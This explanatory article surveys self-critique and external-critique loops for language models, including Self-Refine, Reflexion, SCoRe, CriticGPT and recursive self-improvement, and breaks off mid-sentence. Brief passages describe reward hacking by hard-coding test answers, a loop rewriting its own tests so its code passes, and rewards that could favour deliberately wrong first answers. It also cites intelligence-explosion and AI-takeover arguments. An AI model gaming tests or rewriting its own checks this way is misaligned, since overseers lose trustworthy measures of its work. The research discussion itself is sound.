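# Self-improvement and external critique loops for language models: how they work, what they gain and why they are hard to scale

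## The parts of an improvement loop

A language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer. An improvement loop feeds some of that output back in to make a later answer, or a later model, better. In the simplest loop, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. More ambitious loops train a model on the best of its own answers, or use models in the research that produces their successors. All of these loops use extra computation, so each should be judged by whether it improves results more than using the same computation in a simpler way, such as asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer.

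### One answer, four steps

Most loops repeat four steps: generate an answer, judge it, revise it, and decide whether to stop. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the task is to write a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N.

The generator, the model that writes the first answer, produces a function that steps through the numbers and adds each one to a running total. The function works, returning 5,050 for N = 100 after 101 additions. The same model then receives the task and its own code, with a request for feedback. In this step it acts as the critic, the part of the loop that identifies what is wrong with an answer. Its feedback is that the code is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better. The model then receives the task, the code and the criticism, with a request for a rewrite. Now acting as the reviser, it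 returns a one-line function that uses the formula, which needs one addition, one multiplication and one division however large N is. The critic then reviews the new code. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or when it reaches a fixed limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds.

In symbols, let M be the model, x the task, y<sub>t</sub> the answer after t revisions and f<sub>t</sub> the feedback on it. Each p is the instruction for one step, and the double bar joins pieces of text:

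$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t)$$

Because the reviser reads every earlier draft and criticism, its input grows with each round. Even a single revision, followed by the check that ends the loop, takes four calls to the model, which could instead generate four independent answers.

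This is self-refinement, in which one model writes, criticises and rewrites with no outside information. The loop never runs the code. Running it might reveal that the two functions return different results for negative numbers. For N = −3, the original returns 0 and the rewrite returns 3. The difference may be harmless, since "the sum from 1 to N" hardly makes sense for a negative N, but a model looking only at its own text has no special reason to check. External critique, which comes from another model, a tool, a test or a person, can supply such facts. Many loops also contain a verifier, which scores, accepts or rejects answers and can be anything from a proof checker to a model acting as judge.

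### Sampling, training and the value of a judge

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Providers commonly charge by the token, so tokens are a natural unit for a loop's cost. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can produce different answers. Any loop that works by selecting among answers depends on this variety, because selection can't improve the result if all the answers are identical.

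Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, which also changes the weights, the model produces answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Majority voting samples several independent answers and keeps the most common one. It works without a verifier as long as a program can compare the answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) sampled 32 answers to each question and found that, on three of its test sets, the majority answer was right more often than the average single answer.

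Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@10 is about 65% if the attempts are independent. To give the user that 65%, a system must still pick the right answer out of the ten. A good verifier could do this, but majority voting will usually fail if the same wrong answer turns up three times in ten.

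How much a model can gain by judging its own answers depends on the generation-verification gap: how much better it is at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into something measurable. They take the average quality of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, and subtract the average quality before:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

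Here f is the generator, g the verifier, J the average quality, û<sub>g</sub> the verifier's score and w the rule that turns scores into weights. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. The verifier accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then 60% among the accepted answers, compared with 40% among all of them, so the gap is 20 percentage points. That is a third of the 60 points between the model's original accuracy and 100%, a fraction Song and colleagues call the relative gap.

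Judging is not always easier than writing for a language model, although much of the work on self-improvement assumes it is. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics questions and had each model judge its own answers. Small models such as Llama-2 7B solved some of the problems, but their gap between judging and writing was zero or negative under nearly every method of judging. Among larger models, with a suitable method, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in their original training. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which the gap appears have probably changed, but a loop can still have a judge and gain nothing from it.

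Factual questions are a harder case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier test that found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It attributes this result to facts that the model's training covered well, rather than to the absence of a gap for facts in general. It acknowledges that the general assumption of a gap is fragile when the verifier makes mistakes, and cites other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

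### What the loop changes

The sum function improved, but the model that wrote it did not. Researchers use "self-improvement" both for improving a model's output and for improving the model itself, so the difference is easy to miss. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them mainly by what improves.

| What changes | A typical loop | What remains afterwards | Papers |
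|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, or the tools and notes around the model | Draft, criticise, rewrite | A better answer; sometimes saved tools and notes | 393 |
| The model's weights | Select good outputs and train on them | A different model | 340 |
| The evaluator | Train or rewrite the judge | A different standard of "better" | 318 |
| The research process | Agents propose and run experiments | Methods that later systems can use | 139 |

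The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts show little more than where researchers publish. The collection is a sample that leans heavily towards recent work (74% of the papers date from 2026). One person classified the papers with the help of keyword rules, and the leading companies' unpublished work is missing.

The top row of the table includes both temporary and lasting changes. A rewritten answer helps once, while a tool or set of instructions that an agent saves for itself can help or do damage for as long as it stays in use. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes loops by what they update rather than by where the criticism comes from. Correcting an answer leaves the model itself unchanged, whether the correction comes from an outside tool or from the model.

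Definitions of "self" differ as well, so two papers that report self-improvement can describe very different processes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows a self-improving model to rely on outside teachers, critics and verifiers, provided that the loop runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last. A single polished answer does not meet this definition, but it does meet the looser one used by Chen and colleagues, which requires only that a system help to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs.

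The most important distinction for Chen and colleagues is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded loop improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. An open-ended loop also changes the evaluation criteria or the improvement process, and has no fixed external reference. For example, a loop is bounded if it makes the sum function faster while a fixed set of tests checks that the function is still correct. If the system may also rewrite the tests, it could find better tests than a person would have written, or ones that its current code happens to pass. Nearly all of the surveyed papers study bounded loops, typically using an automatic signal for evaluation and having a person audit the outcome.

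### Ranking the signals

If the loop depends on its evaluator, the evaluator's quality should limit what the loop can do. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals in four levels, and the sum function can illustrate each one.

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers. A checker could confirm that the slow function and the fast one agree for every N from 0 upwards. No exception can slip through, though somebody has to state the claim correctly, including the words "from 0 upwards".
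2. Execution feedback, such as tests and compilers. Running both functions on a few inputs is cheap and the results are real, but they are incomplete. A function that merely looks up the answers for 1, 2 and 3 passes any test that tries only those numbers. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the work.
3. Learned judges: reward models, which learn to predict ratings, and language models acting as graders. A judge of this kind can assess whether code is readable, which no compiler can do. Its own competence limits it, and a generator under pressure to score well can learn its weaknesses.
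4. The model's opinion of itself, including its confidence and the agreement among its own answers. Majority voting belongs on this level. These signals are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Items further down the list are less reliable but apply to more tasks. Few tasks have a proof checker, but a model can give an opinion of its own work on any task.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the gains demonstrated so far follow this order. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code, and both use signals from the top two levels. Systems that try to judge scientific merit have much weaker signals and a much weaker record. The survey calls this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law", and that caution is justified. Strong signals may cause larger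 gains, but they also make gains easier to demonstrate and publish, and either effect would produce the same ordering in the published results. The survey itself gives easy verification as one reason why so many papers deal with code and mathematics.

Separating them requires experiments that keep the task and the model fixed and vary only the signal. The Mirror Loop study, which the survey cites, comes close. It put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-critique with no outside information, and the measured change in informational content fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made the answers change more again. This supports self-assessment's low place in the ranking, though an answer can change a lot without improving.

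The ranking also takes the goal as given. A proof checker will certify a theorem that nobody needed.

### Why few of these loops are recursive

The idea that machines might design better machines is much older than language models. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be, and what resources it would take to build. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made that the central question and compared it with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron and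 dies out if it leads to fewer. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. It improves itself using proof, the strongest verifier on the list.

The first experiments with language models were more modest. In 2022 STaR had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on it. Self-Refine and Reflexion followed in 2023 with loops that criticise and retry while the weights stay fixed. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) came closer to Good's picture. It starts with a short program, the improver, which uses a language model to generate better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, the average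 result on a puzzle about noisy bit patterns rose over the first rounds, and an improver developed on that puzzle also did better than the original on five other tasks. On random 3-SAT logic problems it scored 75.1%, against 21.2% for the original improver. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the results worse.

Even so, Zelikman and colleagues write that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model itself did not change. The word "recursive" fits most of the other early experiments even less well. After Self-Refine fixes the sum function, the same model answers the next question, with the same weaknesses. STaR does change the model, but through a procedure that people wrote and that stays the same in every round.

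*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a system is recursive if a change it keeps alters how it makes the next improvement. STOP meets this test because each improver writes its successor. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. This is much closer to compounding, where each round makes the next round's gain larger or lets the system solve new problems. Rising scores on a puzzle do not establish compounding because, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Scores in individual STOP runs also did not always rise from one round to the next.

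Recursive improvement also does not require a program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's argument as a claim about feedback in technological development, which can involve a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automatic evaluators and computers. Under that interpretation, a laboratory could be improving recursively even if none of its models ever changes its own weights, and the evidence would have to come from the laboratory's rate of progress.

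## Asking a model to revise its own answer

The two best-known revision loops, Self-Refine and Reflexion, differ mainly in how they detect wrong answers, and that difference explains much of the gains from each.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine is the loop of drafting, criticising and rewriting that produced the faster sum function. Each of its three instructions contains worked examples, and the examples of feedback specify both the phrase to change and how to change it. This detail matters more on some tasks than on others. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with general remarks, ChatGPT's score for rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, while its score for speeding up code fell only from 27.5 to 26.0.

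They tried the loop on seven tasks, with these results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, % | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | Concepts covered, % | 15.0 | 45.0 |
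| Speeding up code | Programs improved, % | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics word problems | Solved, % | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two preference scores for the dialogue task add up to 100 because each is the percentage of comparisons that one version won. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked the refined reply 74.6% of the time, whereas two equally good replies would have scored 50 each.

On mathematics the loop gained almost nothing, because the critic rarely detected mistakes. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the word problems at the first attempt, but its feedback on 94% of all the problems was that everything looked good. At least three quarters of its wrong answers must therefore have gone undetected. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics. In 94% of them, the cause was feedback that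 misplaced the error or suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the reviser mishandled good feedback.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Averaged over three models, the score for speeding up code rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in that round, then to 27.9 in the second and 28.8 in the third. Newer models show a similar pattern. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) ran ten rounds on 50 coding tasks with Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Most of the gain in efficiency came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew roughly linearly throughout.

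Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop that starts the task again and carries notes forward:

1. An actor, which is a language model with or without tools, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short note on what went wrong.
4. The loop stores the note in a memory, which usually holds one to three of them, and the actor tries again.

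In one text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but went to the wrong desk, so it couldn't switch on the lamp. The note included the lamp's location, desk 1, and the second attempt succeeded. With notes like this, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated trials. The evaluator was a simple rule that counted an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

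For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the model's tests were less reliable there. Programs that passed every test were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the loop often stopped at a faulty program.

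Shinn and colleagues tested the loop with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The full loop solved 68%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. Without the tests it solved 52%, because the model kept editing programs that already worked. With the tests but no written notes it solved 60%, so the notes helped. However, a difference of eight points is only four problems.

### Taking away the answer key

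Reflexion tested its agent on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each take several facts to answer. An evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. Someone who uses a model to find an answer doesn't have the correct one to compare it with.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a loop in which a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version the loop stopped as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

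| Model and test | First answer, % | Stopped by the answer key, % | Two rounds without the key, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If a loop uses the answer key to revise only wrong answers, it can't lower accuracy, and it can raise accuracy by chance. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two different random guesses among the remaining four would correct half of the errors, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

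The drop to 41.8% was partly due to the wording of the request. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3 points after two rounds. They tested that model on samples of 200 questions, so half a point is one question. Llama-2 lost at least 20 points under every wording. The results are good evidence that revision did not help these models reason, but weaker evidence that it harmed the best of them.

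Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of Self-Refine's successes. The task was to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first instruction never clearly said that all of them were required. The model learned this only from the feedback. In the original experiment, ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0% with revision. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first instruction, a single call reached 81.8%, and adding the revision loop lowered coverage to 75.1%.

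This conclusion applies to reasoning. A model may be much better at judging the tone or safety of a reply than at judging a proof, so revising for tone or safety can still be worthwhile.

### When a round helps

A little algebra explains how the same loop can help one model and harm another. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round. The round fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. The new accuracy is

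$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

and the change is

$$p' - p = (1-p)f - pb$$

The round helps only if p is below f/(f+b). If f and b stay the same, repeated rounds move the accuracy towards that value from either side:

$$p_t = p^* + (1-f-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*), \qquad p^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Take a loop that fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones. It settles at 0.2/0.3, or about 67%.

| Round | Model starting at 50% | Model starting at 80% |
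|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Many | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Revision makes the weaker model more accurate and the stronger one less accurate, even though the loop is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a correct one. At 67% accuracy, each round fixes about 7 answers in 100 and breaks about 7 others, so the answers keep changing but accuracy stays the same.

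An answer key sets b to zero, so the settling point is 100% and any f above zero produces a gain. This is why the results with the key looked so good. Without a key, f can't exceed the share of wrong answers that the critic flags. In the Self-Refine experiment, ChatGPT flagged only 6% of its answers to the word problems but got 25% wrong, so one round could have fixed at most 24% of its errors, even with a perfect reviser.

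*MarkovScale* (2026) also models repeated revision as a process in which the chance that the next answer is right depends only on whether the current one is. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies the two rates to other operations as well as self-revision, and cites Liu and Meng, who independently arrived at the same model.

The rates are probably not constant. Models tend to fix the easiest errors first, so f should fall from round to round, and the settling point is only a rough guide.

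### The two rates in practice

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of one revision on 29 models with downloadable weights. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted fixed and broken answers for several loops, including Self-Refine. The first three rows below come from Zhang, and the last two come from Wan and colleagues' runs of Self-Refine. The rates in the last two rows and all the settling points were calculated from the published counts.

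| Model and test | Before, % | Wrong answers fixed (f), % | Right answers broken (b), % | Settling point, % | After one round, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35 | 19 | 65 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48 | 4 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 89.3 | 35 | 5 | 87 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 17.3 | 33 | 65 | 34 | 33.7 |
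| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7 | 33 | 45 | 43 | 52.0 |

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. When asked to revise their answers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each corrected a third of their errors, but GPT-4o changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o's score still nearly doubled because it started with few right answers, while DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 33 points.

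GPT-4o's two rates also add up to almost exactly 100%, which means the second answer is about equally likely to be right whether the first was right or wrong. The revision therefore works like a fresh attempt under a new instruction. The percentages correspond to 98 puzzles, of which GPT-4o had solved 17 at first, so the match could be partly chance.

The large gain in the top row is suspect. Meta reported about 84% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K when the model could write out its reasoning, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that the set-up handicapped the first answer. If so, this is a similar problem to the one Huang and colleagues found with the required concepts.

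Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. The wording of the request also mattered. On BoolQ, all five instructions that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and forceful instructions to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than they fixed.

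One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every test was independent of the classifier's training.

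On the five tasks that Wan and colleagues used, one round of Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's average from 34% to 36% but lowered o3-mini's from 73% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 61%. Their own method has the model restate the problem as a general template, with its variables and constraints, and then solve it again using the template. It raised the three averages to 51%, 78% and 72%.

Strong models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek stopped at 20% after one round. This fits the idea that the errors left in better models are in how they set up a problem, which a second look rarely catches. But this can't be a general rule, because the rates were equal in the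 Game of 24. A strong model can also lose accuracy from revision even if its errors are no harder to fix, because it has more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

The answer format also matters. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that free-form answers often improved in the first one or two rounds, then drifted as later rounds introduced new mistakes. Multiple-choice answers barely changed, so errors remained.

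### Telling the model what is missing

Most of these tests use questions with one correct answer, while users often ask for revisions of essays, legal arguments and other open-ended work. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of task with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist, with 9.9 yes-or-no items on average, such as whether the answer makes a required point. GPT-4.1 marks every item, and an answer passes only if it satisfies them all. This standard is harsh because a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each item would pass only about 35% of ten-item problems.

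Each of the 34 models had up to five turns. In the unaided version, the model received its previous answer and could either refine it further or stop. In the guided version, it also received the checklist items it had failed.

| Model | First answer, % | Fifth turn, unaided, % | Fifth turn, guided, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
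| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.3% was the best unaided result. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figure describes the models of 2025 and gives little indication of the best that current models can do. In a different test, *CCTU* (2026), the later model Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors when given detailed feedback on the tool-use rules it had broken, the highest share of any model tested.

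Lee and colleagues also showed two models the full checklist without marking the failed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. The researchers conclude that the models could correct their answers but couldn't identify what to correct. When models saw only half of the checklist items, they addressed those and mostly missed the rest.

Part of this jump may come from seeing the checklist rather than from revising. The checklist contains the grading criteria, and the models wrote their first answers without it. As with the required concepts, a fair comparison would give a model the checklist at the start and count how many first answers pass.

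Learning only that an answer is wrong helps much less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models whether each of their answers to four-option questions was correct. This added between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) compared with ordinary self-revision. Small models struggle even when given more information. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) showed models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (weights) the correct answers to questions the models had got wrong. Each model then wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and tried again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

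### Training a model to correct itself

Training might produce good revisions where instructions alone don't. The obvious method is to collect cases in which a model turned a wrong answer into a right one and fine-tune it on them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, and it failed in two ways. The model learned to correct the kinds of mistakes in the training data, but its own mistakes changed as it learned. It also learned to write the best first answer it could and leave it unchanged, which was an easier way to do well in training than learning to revise.

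Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts fell into the same habit. Their method, SCoRe, adds two measures against it. In its first stage, training rewards a correct second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first one, so the improvement has to come from the revision. The second stage trains both attempts, with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

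$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, and breaking a right one costs α.

If α is above 1, the bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. The second stage also gives a reward of 1 for a correct first answer, so two correct answers receive 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one receives 1 + α. The mathematics results show no sign of this behavior, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

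| | First attempt, % | Second attempt, % | Wrong answers fixed, % | Right answers broken, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 15 | 2 |

In the formula, training raised the settling point from about 24% to 86%, mostly because the model left more of its right answers alone. A fairer test of revision is to compare it with the best single answer that similar training could produce. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model to improve only its first attempt, it reached 61.8% in one call. SCoRe reached 64.4% in two, so the second call added 2.6 points. On the HumanEval programming problems, where they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, the second attempt helped more, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

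SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not when the model is in use. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise its answer only once, so their results don't show that a third attempt would help.

### Checking within a single answer

Reasoning models now do some of this revision in the long working they write before answering. They often write a word such as "Wait", recheck a step and try another approach. Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

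*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested whether "Wait" in a model's reasoning signals a mistake. Researchers inserted errors into some pieces of unfinished reasoning and let models continue. Before reinforcement learning, "Wait" followed 47.1% of the pieces with an error and 19.9% of those without; afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at noticing errors but also somewhat more likely to raise false alarms. If one step in ten contained an error, about three quarters of the trained model's alarms would still be false. A false alarm uses only some extra tokens if the model checks the step and keeps it, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct line of reasoning.

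Measuring this behaviour is harder than counting words. On a small sample of sentences, experts found that real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training, but according to one of the two language models used as judges, they fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

A model that checks its work while reasoning has less to gain from being asked to revise its answer. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did most of its checking in the first turn. When it was asked to refine its answer further, its reasoning became 70% shorter, and in one example it mainly confirmed that the earlier solution looked consistent. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro more room to reason improved its answers, but it still gained little from one turn to the next. Unless the request to revise adds new information, such a model repeats a search it has just done.

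## Getting criticism from another model, a tool or a person

An outside critic can give a model new information that it wouldn't get from just being asked to revise. Anyone adding a critic has to decide who or what it will be, what it may read and run, and how many false alarms to accept to catch more errors. In the early experiments, models wrote criticism to help people, who made the final decisions.

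### Helping people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example from their data, a story's quiet king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the setting is a video game.

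To test whether a model's critiques help people find flaws, researchers asked participants to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

That result could simply reflect people accepting whatever a model suggests, so Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and later judge the criticism. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers considered 73% of the unaided criticism valid, and 71% of the aided criticism. The model's help therefore increased the amount of criticism with little change in its quality. The published averages imply that valid points rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary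 and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

The models seemed better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A loop that uses only written criticism may therefore miss some problems the critic can detect.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, in three steps:

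1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a short program that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor, who knows where the bug is, compares several critiques of the altered program.
3. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to earn high ones.

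The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Raters often disagreed about which critique of unaltered code was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

In one published example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass this check, since "/safedir-old", for example, starts with the same characters. But it also wrongly criticized the function for being unable to write to files, which the task didn't require.

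McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They thought some people could surely have outperformed the models.

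Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The margin was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, all of which a person had already caught once:

| Critiques compared | Raters preferred the first, % |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and an unaided person | 62.8 |
| A person using CriticGPT and an unaided person | 60.4 |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7 |

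OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) summarised the result in the second row as people with CriticGPT's help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. The first row shows that CriticGPT did about as well without human help. People started from CriticGPT's draft and contributed mainly by removing some of its comments, less often by adding their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working without CriticGPT invented the fewest bugs.

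CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not programming tasks, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that much only 6% of the time. Selection may explain some of this difference, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

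The critics did not significantly help contractors judge competition programming solutions. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard problem was correct, without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critics didn't help because each had only one attempt at a solution, while many solutions had been sampled to find each difficult pair. CriticGPT also learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so the performance of a critic trained this way depends on how closely the planted bugs match real ones.

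### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that does not exist. Recall is the share of real flaws it finds, and precision is the share of its complaints that are correct. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real flaw and a nonexistent one.

CriticGPT has a setting that controls this balance. The system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

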